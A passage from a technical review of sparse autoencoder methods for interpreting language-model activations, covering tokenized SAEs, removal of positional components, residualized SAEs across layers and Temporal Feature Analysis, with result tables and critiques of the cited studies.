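| TopK with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Dooms and Wilhelm call these results preliminary because the samples are small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two averages of 20 scores has a standard error of about 0.3. The complexity gains of 1.8 and 1.3 points would then be too large to be chance, but the tokenized TopK SAE's lead over the public one, 3.0 against 2.5, could easily be due to chance. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from comparing with ordinary SAEs that were unusually focused on tokens.

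Latents can be "more complex" without being abstract. Dooms and Wilhelm describe the first 25 latents of the tokenized TopK SAE, and only one follows the theme of a passage (movie plots). Most respond to parts of words, pairs of words such as "shown that", or words near punctuation. Removing single tokens seems to have let many latents represent the next most frequent local patterns instead.

### What the table costs

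GPT-2's table contains 50,257 × 768 ≈ 39 million numbers, while the encoder and decoder of an SAE with 12,288 latents contain 19 million together, so adding the table triples the SAE's size. The table can still be large relative to bigger SAEs, because vocabularies have grown too. Qwen3-8B has 151,936 tokens, so its table would hold 622 million numbers, compared with about 520 million for one of the Qwen team's SAEs with 64,000 latents. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest storing vectors only for the more common half of the vocabulary, but they did not test this.

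A more serious drawback is dead latents, which never or almost never fire. In GPT-2's layers 5 to 10, between 10% and 50% of the tokenized latents were dead, with the highest rates in the earlier layers. The ordinary TopK SAEs had between half as many dead latents and about the same number. At 50%, only about 6,100 of the 12,288 latents are in use. Dooms and Wilhelm used none of the usual remedies, such as an extra loss term that revives unused latents, so better training might solve the problem. Conerly, Templeton and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that less than 1% of their latents were dead.

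Some of the experiments also had a bug that kept the table from learning. The paper reports it for the ReLU SAE with a table in the layer 8 comparison. Notes on the released files suggest that it affected more runs, because they list tables fixed at twice the isolated-token vectors for the experiments that varied the sparsity budget, the initialization and the number of latents. By the arithmetic above, a factor of two is far too large, and the latents would have to cancel the excess. The bug therefore probably made Tokenized SAEs look worse than they are, but it also makes the 25% figure less certain.

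### The objection about 50,000 extra vectors

The most important criticism in the comments is that the table might help only by making the dictionary bigger. A tokenized SAE for GPT-2 with 12,288 latents can use more than 62,000 vectors for reconstruction, five times as many as the ordinary SAE it is compared with, and larger dictionaries reconstruct better at the same k.

Dooms and Wilhelm compared tokenized and ordinary SAEs across dictionary sizes at k = 30. A tokenized SAE with 8 latents per dimension had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary one with 64. In GPT-2, the tokenized SAE has 6,144 latents plus 50,257 table entries and the ordinary one has 49,152 latents, so the totals are fairly close. But the SAEs were trained on only 130 million tokens, and the large ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster at the end. Large dictionaries take longer to train, so stopping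 early puts them at a disadvantage.

The commenter proposed a stricter test, with these two SAEs trained on 300 million tokens:

- an ordinary SAE with about 56,000 latents and k = 30
- a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 latents, 50,000 table entries and k = 29, since the table adds one more vector on every token

If the tokenized SAE did better, that would show the table is useful. The commenter thought that even a tie would favor the tokenized SAE, because it trains faster and 50,000 of its vectors are already interpreted. If it did worse, fixed token vectors would be a poor assumption to build into an SAE. Dooms called the suggestion fair and promised to look into it. Later comments under the username tdooms report no results for this test or for subtracting the table before the encoder.

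Even this comparison would match only the number of vectors. The ordinary SAE would have about 1.8 times as many parameters, because its latents need an encoder and table entries don't. Its latents could also vary in strength and serve several tokens, while a table entry always has the same strength. The SAE could therefore use its vectors more efficiently, since many table entries are near-duplicates. The median entry has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with its closest neighbor, which is often a variant of the same word, such as "The" with and without a preceding space.

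Large ordinary SAEs learn part of such a table on their own. In the SAE with 64 latents per dimension, about 25% of the latents resembled a table entry, with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.9. In smaller SAEs the share reached 66%. The objection is therefore strongest for researchers who can train a very large dictionary and only care about reconstruction. It matters less to someone who wants a short list of latents without the tokens, since a larger ordinary dictionary makes that list longer.

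### Evidence from larger models

As of December 2026, the Tokenized SAE appears to have no published replication and no test on a model larger than Pythia 1.4B, so it is unknown whether the benefit holds at the scale of current models.

The benefit might shrink with scale, because latents for exactly one token become rarer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched public SAEs for latents that respond to a single word. The number they found, as a percentage of the number of latents in one layer, was 1.48% in GPT-2, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B.

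But Cho and colleagues count only complete words, and they require a latent's highest activation to be much higher than its second highest. A latent that fired equally strongly on every "oven" would fail this test, even though a stored vector could replace it. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of how useful a table would be in larger models.

Their deletion experiments are more relevant. They selected latents whose directions closely match a token's embedding, subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active, and measured how much the model's score for that token as the next token changed. As controls, they deleted other latents with similar activation strengths. Deleting the token latents lowered the score significantly more than deleting the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The effect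 was largest for numbers and function words and much smaller for ordinary nouns.

So larger models still use these directions, and an analysis of how a model produces its output has to include the table as well as the latents. The table's entries are easy to include because each depends only on the current token. But similar entries need careful interpretation. According to another comment on Dooms and Wilhelm's account, if the entries for all number tokens point the same way, a later layer that reads from the entry for "9" may only be detecting that the token is a number.

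Others have since tried to handle token latents without removing the token. *VASAE* (2026) describes an SAE with one latent per vocabulary item and an extra loss term that ties the latents' directions to the token embeddings. This gives every latent a name, but the latents still use up the sparsity budget. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) also criticize SAEs for often finding only token-specific or very local concepts. They encourage some latents to stay similar from one token to the next. As Wang and colleagues note, such an SAE still has to reproduce each token's activation, so some of its latents must continue to represent the token.

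## Removing position

Like the current token, position is known for every activation without labeling, but it has far fewer possible values. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so storing one vector per position would take about 0.8 million numbers, compared with 39 million for its token table. Few researchers train an SAE to learn a token's position, so position looks easy to remove.

### GPT-2's input layer

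Before GPT-2's first layer, an activation is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. A researcher can therefore compute every possible activation at that point by adding each of the 50,257 embeddings to each of the 1,024 position vectors, and see how an SAE responds to all of them.

One SAE for this layer has 24,576 latents and was trained only on sequences of 128 tokens. To find its positional latents, we can average each latent's activation at each position and score the latent by its highest average. The scores fall off quickly, and only about 50 latents are clearly positional. Each fires over a range of positions, probably because neighboring position vectors are so similar that separate latents for them would waste the sparsity budget.

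Fifty positional latents are only 0.2% of the dictionary, so removing position would hardly shorten it. Removal would free a larger share of the sparsity budget, because every token has a position. If two positional latents fire on each token and the budget is 30, position takes up 7% of it. Subtraction is also exact here, since the position vectors are in GPT-2's weights and the remainder is the token's embedding.

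Removing position has a larger benefit on long texts. Beyond position 128, this SAE's reconstructions are worse than a random vector of similar length. The positional latents respond as if the token came much earlier, and other latents fire on the wrong tokens. A latent for arrows such as "->" also fires on "leep" late in a text. Subtracting the position vector first would prevent this failure, because "leep" would then give the same remainder at position 10 and position 900. Training on some longer texts might also fix it.

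### A curve cut into pieces

A list of positional latents also hides how the positions are related. Suppose the position vector moves around a circle as the text goes on. Eight latents spaced evenly around the circle can reconstruct every point exactly if two neighbors fire together in the right proportion. The researcher then sees eight latents with labels like "positions 40 to 70", although a single angle is enough to specify any point on the circle.

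In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model, given text with a fixed line width, tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Ten features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, respond to overlapping ranges of this count, and usually two are active at once. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the feature-based description a "complexity tax".

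Storing position as a curve means an SAE doesn't have to cut it into pieces, but this doesn't help with other smooth structure. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, an image model that divides a picture into patches and treats them much like tokens. In its later layers, position takes up only about two dimensions. After they removed position, the activations from a single image still formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, which an SAE would have to cut into pieces.

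### Estimating position in later layers

In later layers, the researcher has to estimate the positional component from activations. Position still affects SAEs in these layers. In SAEs for most of GPT-2's layers, the latents' average activation rises and falls about twice over the 1,024 positions, and zeroing or shuffling the position vectors removes the pattern.

The simplest estimate of position's contribution is the average activation at each position over many texts, minus the overall average, as in the decomposition by Song and Zhong. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) averaged over 32,000 texts, which makes sampling noise negligible. With 32 texts, the noise would be about 3% of the variance that position doesn't explain. If position explained only 1% of the variance, subtracting those averages would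 add more variance than it removed.

A researcher can reduce the noise by fitting a smooth curve instead of a free vector for each position. For positions p from 1 to T, the curve could be a sum of slow waves:

m(p) = a₀ + a₁ cos(π(p − ½)/T) + … + a₉ cos(9π(p − ½)/T)

Each a is a vector with as many entries as the activation. With ten terms, GPT-2's positional component needs 7,680 numbers instead of 786,432 and spans at most ten dimensions. If the noise were independent between positions, the fit would reduce it by a factor of about 100. The actual reduction is smaller because nearby tokens in a text share a topic.

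The smooth curve fits GPT-2's position averages well. Song and Zhong found that the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the pattern of similarities between those averages. For BERT on computer code, they account for only 70%, so a smooth curve would miss much more.

Neither method separates position from content that tends to occur there, such as titles at the start of documents. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoids this problem by averaging over sequences of random tokens. Song and Zhong found that the smooth structure persists on random tokens in BLOOM, another language model. However, the averages may still differ from those in ordinary text.

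In GPT-2, a researcher could also run the same passage twice with different position numbers, for example 1 to 100 and then 301 to 400. Only the position numbers would differ, so any difference between the two sets of activations would come from position. These pairs would work like the replicates in genomics. They would also show how much the effect of position depends on the token, which an average can't represent.

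### The first few tokens

The first position needs separate treatment because its extreme activations would bend a smooth curve toward them. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the activation at the first position depends only on the first token, at every layer. In the Llama and Mistral models they studied, the input always starts with a beginning-of-sequence marker, so the first activation is the same in every text and one stored vector reproduces it exactly. The Qwen model they studied doesn't add a marker, so its first activation varies with the text. A researcher could store a vector for every possible first token, but leaving the first position out of the SAE's training data is much easier.

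The special treatment should apply to the marker wherever it occurs, rather than to a fixed position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker eight places later, it still received over 90% of the attention in the most affected heads. This matters when SAE training data packs several documents into one sequence, because a marker can then occur anywhere.

The next few tokens are also unusual. Dong and colleagues found that after the first layer of their models, only about the first four positions have clearly distinct averages, but by the seventh layer, all positions do. A reasonable estimate would therefore use a separate vector for each of the first few positions and a smooth curve for the rest.

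### Models with rotary positions

The case for removing position is weaker in most current models, which use rotary embeddings and add no position vector to the residual stream. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares small text encoders that differ in how they encode position. With learned position vectors, a probe that predicts position from the activations explains 82% to 99% of the variance in position in every layer but the last. With rotary embeddings, it explains at most 32%.

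In these encoders, every token can attend to the whole text. A language model's masking limits each token to itself and earlier tokens, which adds another source of positional information. The third token divides its attention among three tokens and the 300th among 300, so their activations differ systematically even if the rotary comparison depends only on distance. But the difference between having 300 and 301 tokens to attend to is tiny. Ruscio and colleagues found that the dependence of attention on absolute position falls by a factor of about four after the first five tokens, halves again by around the twelfth, and is small beyond the 25th, so vectors for the first 25 positions would probably capture much of the effect.

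Mannes, Maturi and colleagues trained SAEs on four image models with learned position vectors (*How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, 2026). In one model, about 20 of 3,840 latents divide the image into bands of rows and columns, and the other three have similar sets. They found no comparable latents in models with rotary position embeddings, although their SAEs were less reliable on those models.

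They also tried removing position partway through each network. In the models with position vectors, position did not return after they zeroed the positional latents at an early layer. In the rotary models, they switched off the rotations in the first six layers, and the remaining six rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. So a researcher who trains SAEs on several layers of a rotary model can't assume that the positional component at one layer carries over to the next.

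### Position within a sentence or paragraph

The number of tokens since the start of the text may also be the wrong variable. The distance from the last full stop or line break is more useful to a model because it helps predict when a sentence or paragraph will end. Averaging by position number hardly captures this distance, since the 57th token can be at the beginning of a sentence in one text and at the end of a sentence in another.

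In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, that track several kinds of position in Gemma 2 2B. For each dense latent, they measured how strongly the activations pointed along its direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They then computed the rank correlation between this value and the token's distance from the last full stop, from the last line break and from the start of the text. They counted a latent as tracking position if a correlation was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model.

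A researcher could record these distances and condition on them too, but they are only approximations. One paragraph-tracking latent did not respond to line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraph boundaries. A table based on the last line break would count each inserted break as the start of a new paragraph. Full stops and line breaks also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell sentence tracking from paragraph tracking.

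Some counts also don't form a curve that a researcher could store. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric size in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. They found one-dimensional curves for quantities that the model can compute locally from the tokens, and higher-dimensional or incoherent representations for the others.

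### Deleting the dense latents

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because non-negative codes need two latents to represent a value that can be positive or negative. Since they fire so often, dense latents take up a large share of the sparsity budget, and some researchers have added penalties to get rid of them.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are artifacts of SAE training. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the space spanned by its dense latents from all activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. As a control, they deleted the space spanned by an equal number of other latents, and dense latents formed as before. They got the same result with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

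The dense latents therefore come from something in the activations, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is useful to the model. If the activations varied along ten fixed directions that no later computation used, an SAE would probably still learn dense latents for them, and deleting those directions would have the same effect.

The experiment also shows little about position in particular. In the last layer, many dense latents relate to the output, such as the first letter of the next token, while the sentence and paragraph latents occur much earlier. Sun and colleagues tested whether some other dense latents affect the model and found, for instance, that deleting the direction of one changed how certain the model's predictions were. For the position-tracking latents, they rely on correlations and example texts. They also say they have explained less than half of all dense latents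 and that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

The experiment shows that removing a subspace from the activations before training can keep a whole class of latents from forming, so a shorter list of latents is not evidence that the removed part was noise. Unlike subtraction, deletion also removes any part of other features that lies in that subspace.

### Does the model use positional vectors?

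Several experiments have changed the positional part of the activations and measured the effect on the model. Wang deleted the two strongest positional directions at every layer. To measure copying, Wang gave the models a sequence of random tokens twice and recorded how much better they predicted it the second time.

| Model | Copying ability lost | Added cross-entropy on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
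| GPT-2 | 31% | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2% | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 2% | 0.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 32% | 4.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 88% | 6.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 68% | 9.3 |

Deleting two random directions had little effect in any of these models. Deleting the position directions harmed the rotary Pythia models most, even though position should matter less in their residual streams. Cross-entropy rose by 9.3 in the largest model, which means it practically stopped working, since guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives only 10.8. These directions must therefore carry more than position. Wang estimated them from averages that seem to include the first token, so that token's extreme activations probably dominate the result. Position may still matter in the larger GPT-2 models, where the deletion did little harm, because position occupies about 11 dimensions in GPT-2 and Wang deleted only two.

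Dong and colleagues removed positional information from the vectors that attention copies from one token to another. When they removed the positional deviation from the first four tokens of Llama 3 8B, perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) rose from 6.7 to over 1,000. Removing it from later tokens had almost no effect.

This result overstates how much the model depends on position. Removing the first tokens' vectors altogether raised perplexity only to 16. Removing just the deviation leaves the overall average in place, so the first tokens pass on a vector that the model never normally receives from them, and this probably causes most of the damage. Still, anyone who tests an SAE inside the model has to add the positional component back to the reconstruction, and even a moderate error at the first few tokens could raise perplexity substantially.

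Replacing one position with another is a better test because the activations stay closer to normal. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the actual character count and added the average for a different count. This changed where Claude 3.5 Haiku broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve. When they deleted those dimensions instead, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

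Mannes and colleagues did something similar with the positional latents of image models. When they swapped these latents' values between matching patches of different images, classification accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Swapping the values between patches of the same image, which scrambles position, lowered accuracy by a further 24 to 31 points.

These models use position, so explanations of their predictions have to include the stored positional component, just as they would have to include a token table. Gurnee and colleagues used stored averages in an experiment to change what the model did, which suggests that having to include this component needn't be a drawback.

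### Testing latents one at a time

Some researchers have proposed treating position as a special case in any SAE. Even if an SAE separates position from content perfectly, turning position, a smooth quantity, into latents probably makes it harder to interpret. A worse outcome would be latents that mix the two, such as one that fires on "the" but only early in a text.

The proposal includes a simple test, which calculates the share of variance in each latent's activation that position explains, using the latent's average activation at each position. If the share is close to 0% or 100% for every latent, the SAE has separated position from content, while values in between indicate mixing.

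This test misses many mixed latents, because a sparse latent is zero on most tokens, whatever their position. Suppose a latent is 1 on a tenth of the tokens in the first quarter of each text and 0 on all other tokens. Position fully determines where it can fire, but explains only about 8% of its variance. If the latent fired on only one in a thousand tokens in that quarter, position would explain less than 0.1%.

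Comparing the latent's score with scores for randomly shuffled positions would show whether a small share is more than chance. Another option is to calculate the share only over occurrences of the tokens on which the latent fires. Position would then explain all of the variance for a latent that fires on every "the" in the first quarter and no others. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses a related measure, the mutual information between activation and position, for GPT-2's individual neurons. Most of the position neurons it identifies are in layers 0 to 2, so the early layers are a good place to look for mixed latents too.

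A latent can also fire more at some positions because the content it responds to is more common there. For example, a latent that responds to the style of headlines will fire mostly at the start of documents, where headlines are. A researcher can check this by placing the same headline later in a text. If the latent still fires, it responds to the wording, and the link with position comes from the training data.

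## Removing what the context or an earlier layer predicts

A table or a smooth curve is enough to store the effect of a token or a position. Much more of an activation becomes predictable if the known variable is a vector, such as the activation at an earlier layer or the activations of the preceding tokens. A table can't list every value of such a vector, so the researcher has to fit a function that computes the known component.

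### A linear map between layers

The residual stream carries information forward, so SAEs trained separately on layers 6 and 12 may both spend latents on the same properties. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, try to prevent this with Residualized SAEs. They choose a few layers of a model and use ridge regression on 500,000 tokens to predict each chosen layer from the one before it:

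predicted activation at layer 12 = A × (activation at layer 6) + c

A is a square matrix and c is a vector. The remainder is the actual activation at layer 12 minus this prediction. They rescale the remainder to a standard size and train an SAE on it with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token instead of the exact number on each token. The first chosen layer has no earlier one to predict it from, so they subtract only its mean.

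If A were the identity matrix and c were zero, the remainder would be the sum of what layers 7 to 12 added to the residual stream. The fitted map also removes anything those layers add that is a linear function of the earlier activation. Suppose layers 7 to 12 respond to a "France" direction by adding a "Paris" direction of proportional strength. A can reproduce this step, so subtracting the prediction removes the "Paris" direction before the SAE is applied, even though that direction is new at layer 12. The remainder is only the part of the activation that a linear map can't predict, although Poduval and colleagues describe it as what is new at a layer.

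To reconstruct layer 12, they start from the reconstruction of layer 6:

x̂₁₂ = A x̂₆ + c + (rescaled SAE output at layer 12)

With layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, they apply this rule three times. The reconstruction of layer 18 is then a sum of latents from all four SAEs, plus constants. The latents from layer 12 pass through one map, those from layer 6 through two and those from layer 0 through three. A researcher can therefore still inspect the latents that make up the known component. But the reconstruction uses about 4k active latents, compared with k for an ordinary SAE at that layer.

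Errors travel along the same chain:

error at layer 12 = A × (error at layer 6) + error of the layer 12 SAE

The layer 12 SAE trains on remainders computed from the true activations at layer 6, so it never learns to correct the first term.

### Lower explained variance, better predictions

Poduval and colleagues compared Residualized SAEs with ordinary ones on Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. For Pythia, they used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, with budgets from 40 to 320 active latents. For Gemma, they used layers spaced 4, 6 or 8 apart, with a budget of 160. Every SAE had 65,536 latents and trained on 500 million tokens.

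| | Ordinary SAEs | Residualized SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, explained variance (k = 40 to 320) | 0.823 to 0.902 | 0.780 to 0.864 |
| Pythia, accuracy with five latents (k = 40) | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Gemma, added cross-entropy, layers replaced in sequence | 1.591 to 2.371 | 0.743 to 1.093 |
| Gemma, accuracy with five latents (layers 4 apart) | 0.865 | 0.901 |

Poduval and colleagues measured cross-entropy in two ways. In the first test, every SAE received activations from an undisturbed run of the model. Residualized SAEs did better at every budget, reaching a cross-entropy of 2.398 on Pythia at k = 320, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. In the second test, they replaced the layers in sequence during a single run, so each later SAE received activations that earlier replacements had already changed. Residualized SAEs again did better on Gemma at every spacing, but on Pythia they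 did better only at budgets of 160 and 320, and ordinary SAEs did better at the smallest budgets. Poduval and colleagues think this is because a very sparse code misses too much of the remainder, which the chain of maps cannot restore.

Even in the better results of the second test, Gemma predicts text much worse than normal. Its cross-entropy rises by 0.743 to 1.093, which makes its perplexity two to three times its normal value. With ordinary SAEs, perplexity is five to eleven times its normal value.

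Explained variance weights each direction by its variance, but later layers may depend heavily on directions with little variance. Suppose an activation has a variance of 100, of which 90 comes from an earlier layer and 10 is new. An ordinary SAE might recover 84 of the 90 and 2 of the 10, or 86% in total. A Residualized SAE might recover 76 of the 90 and 7 of the 10, or 83%. If the next-token prediction depends mainly on the new part, the second reconstruction is much more useful, because it preserves 70% of that part instead of 20%. Poduval and colleagues favor this explanation.

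The number of latents probably contributes too. In the first test, the reconstruction of the last chosen layer overwrites the effects of all earlier replacements. The result for Pythia therefore depends only on layer 18, where the Residualized SAEs can use about four times as many active latents as the ordinary SAE. With seven chosen layers in Gemma, the last reconstruction can use about 1,120 latents instead of 160. A stricter comparison would give the ordinary SAE at the last layer the same total number of active latents. The extra latents did not raise explained variance, though, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

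In the second test, Residualized SAEs have another advantage. An ordinary SAE at layer 12 receives activations that differ from its training data, because the errors from layer 6 have passed through the layers in between. The Residualized SAE subtracts a prediction based on the *reconstructed* activation at layer 6, so errors that spread roughly linearly appear in both the activation and the prediction, and cancel before they reach the SAE.

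Poduval and colleagues also compared the damage from replacing all four Pythia layers at once to the sum of the damages from replacing each layer alone. The joint damage was much smaller than the sum for ordinary SAEs, but closer to it for Residualized SAEs with k of at least 80. This makes the joint effect easier to predict from single-layer tests, but not necessarily smaller.

### Better for reading, worse for deleting

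The accuracies in the table come from sparse probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a label, such as the topic of a news article, from only the few most useful latents. The advantage of Residualized SAEs on Pythia was largest at k = 40 and almost disappeared by k = 320.

The gain seems more likely to come from the Residualized SAEs having more room for properties that become clear only at the layer in question than from their having fewer duplicates. If all four ordinary dictionaries contained the same feature, several of the five chosen latents could be copies of it. But on Gemma, accuracy also rose from 0.786 to 0.840 when only one latent was chosen, and duplicates among the chosen latents can't explain that. The directions in the dictionaries were also not very redundant. On Pythia at k = 80, the average similarity between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbor was 0.222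 for ordinary SAEs and 0.189 for Residualized ones.

Residualized SAEs did worse at removing a spurious attribute. The test uses a classifier trained on data in which two attributes coincide, such as gender and profession. The researcher deletes the latents most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. The score is positive if it gets better and negative if it gets worse.

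| Latents deleted | SAEs | k = 40 | k = 80 | k = 160 | k = 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | Ordinary | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Fixed total | Residualized | 0.032 | 0.002 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Same number per layer | Ordinary | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.013 | −0.043 |
| Same number per layer | Residualized | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.124 | −0.077 |

Both kinds of SAE did poorly, but the Residualized SAEs scored lower at every budget. Poduval and colleagues conclude that deleting the Residualized SAEs' latents can also remove useful information. They don't identify the cause, but overlap between known and hidden structure could produce this result. A regression on layer 6 has the same problem as an average over the occurrences of "oven". If gender is already present at layer 6 and profession becomes clear only by layer 12, A will associate the gender direction with the professions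 that tend to accompany it. Deleting a gender latent at layer 6 would then also change the profession predicted at layer 12.

Probing would not reveal this problem, because reading a latent leaves the rest of the activation in place. In another deletion test, Poduval and colleagues removed the latents for one concept and measured whether this mainly affected the classifier for that concept. Residualized SAEs scored higher when the deletions covered every layer (0.252 against 0.220 on Gemma) and about the same when the total number of deletions was fixed. Latents that are specific to a concept score well on this test, but the spurious-attribute test also requires the deletion to leave a correlated concept intact.

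### The preceding text as the known variable

The other candidate for a known variable is the text so far. A property such as "this passage is in English" holds for hundreds of tokens, but an ordinary SAE has to use some of its limited number of active latents to represent it on every token. When that limit is tight, the SAE may drop the latent on some tokens to represent something else, so the latent turns on and off although the passage stays in English. If a predictor supplied whatever had not changed since the earlier tokens, the SAE would only need to represent the changes.

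Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, give a theoretical version of this complaint. Minimizing reconstruction error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable code, if the penalty is minus the logarithm of the code's prior probability. For a text of T tokens, the SAE's penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product:

penalty(z₁, …, z_T) = penalty(z₁) + … + penalty(z_T)

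prior(z₁, …, z_T) = prior(z₁) × … × prior(z_T)

Lubana and colleagues conclude that using an SAE assumes the features at each token are independent draws from one distribution, so the features at one token are unrelated to those at the next, and late tokens need no more latents than early ones. They found that neither assumption holds in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the number of directions in use grows with position, and up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations.

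The argument is correct about the penalty, but a prior does not prevent codes from being correlated. An ordinary SAE can still keep a latent active throughout a passage if the activations require it, though the penalty is no lower when it does. The 80% figure also overstates how predictable activations are, because the best combination of the 500 earlier vectors is chosen using the current one. Even 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly over Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

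In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested more directly whether ordinary SAEs miss information from earlier tokens. They added the previous token's latents to an SAE's reconstruction, with a fitted weight for each latent. This removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the remaining error in a small Pythia model and about 0.4% in Gemma 2 2B. Latents from unrelated documents did not help, so the gain is real but tiny. Each latent could contribute only along its own direction, which limited the correction, but the result still suggests that context is more likely to shorten the code than to make the reconstruction much more accurate.

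### A predictable part and a novel part

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts that share one dictionary:

activation ≈ D × predictable code + D × novel code

To compute the predictable code, the method encodes the current activation and all earlier ones with the dictionary. An attention layer then compares the current encoding with the earlier ones and returns a weighted mixture of the earlier ones. The method subtracts the resulting prediction from the current activation and encodes the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK, which gives the novel code. Only the novel code has a sparsity budget. Training minimizes the error of the two parts together.

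The name "predictable" is slightly misleading, because the current activation helps choose which earlier tokens enter the mixture. The preceding text alone is therefore not enough to compute the predictable part, which contains more than that text would predict.

Lubana and colleagues trained this model and several ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives explained variance, except in the last row.

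| | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BatchTopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, both parts | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Novel part alone | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Predictable part alone | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Separate model trained only to predict | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Predictable part's share of the norm | 76% | 81% | 74% |

The predictable part makes up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explains at most 17% of the variance. The common mean can account for much of this difference, because it adds length without explaining any variance. Lubana and colleagues also argue that a slowly changing signal dominates the average size of the activation. They note that the 80% agrees with their earlier figure for the previous 500 activations, but that figure was a share of variance, not of length. Explained variance is a better guide to what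 context adds, because an ordinary SAE already stores the mean in its bias without using any of its budget.

The separately trained predictor explains about twice as much as the predictable part of the full model. In the full model, both parts are trained to explain the same activations, and the loss doesn't determine how much each should explain. Early in training the novel part contributes most of the reconstruction, and later the predictable part usually takes over much of it. In some runs the novel part then took over again and made the predictable part useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama until Lubana and colleagues switched from TopK to BatchTopK. At a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part never became dominant.

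They suggest training the predictable part to reconstruct the activation on its own and the novel part to reconstruct what is left. This would be the statisticians' two-step procedure of regressing first and then factoring the residuals. It would make the division reproducible, but it would also assign any structure that the two parts could share to the predictor.

A later comparison contradicted the claim that Temporal Feature Analysis matches the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs. Luo and colleagues retrained it with 16,384 latents, 20 active latents in the novel code and about 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B it explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for a BatchTopK SAE. On the small Pythia model it explained 91%, compared with 94% for the SAE. The novel code also had a lower automated interpretability score than the ordinary latents, at 0.78 against 0.87 on Gemma.

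Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They trained on half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues and used the TopK version that had caused problems with Llama. Temporal Feature Analysis may therefore do better with more tuning, but its reconstruction does not match that of ordinary SAEs in every setting.

### Stories and garden-path sentences

Lubana and colleagues designed their main tests to find structure that lasts longer than one token. For one test, GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and marked where each event began and ended. The researchers then compared the codes of every pair of tokens in a story. The predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. The novel codes and the codes of ordinary SAEs had little similarity in either case, and clustering them mostly grouped tokens by the words themselves.

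Part of this result follows from the design. Each predictable code is a mixture of earlier codes, so neighboring tokens that draw on the same earlier tokens will have similar codes regardless of the tokens' own content. A running average of activations would also have this property, which makes it a useful baseline. The sharp boundaries between events are more informative than the similarity within events, because a running average would blur the boundaries.

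Another test used garden-path sentences, which readers misread at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until "the boat" shows that it is a verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues averaged the codes separately over the subject, the verb and the object, then compared the averages. The similarities between these averages were nearly the same in both versions for the predictable codes but varied strongly for the other codes. Clustering the predictable codes also grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the codes of ordinary SAEs suggested the misleading one.

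Lubana and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictable codes capture the correct structure. But the model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "man" can't depend on the words that follow. The similarities could stay the same between the two versions because the predictable code has resolved the ambiguity or because it is insensitive to the words that differ, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

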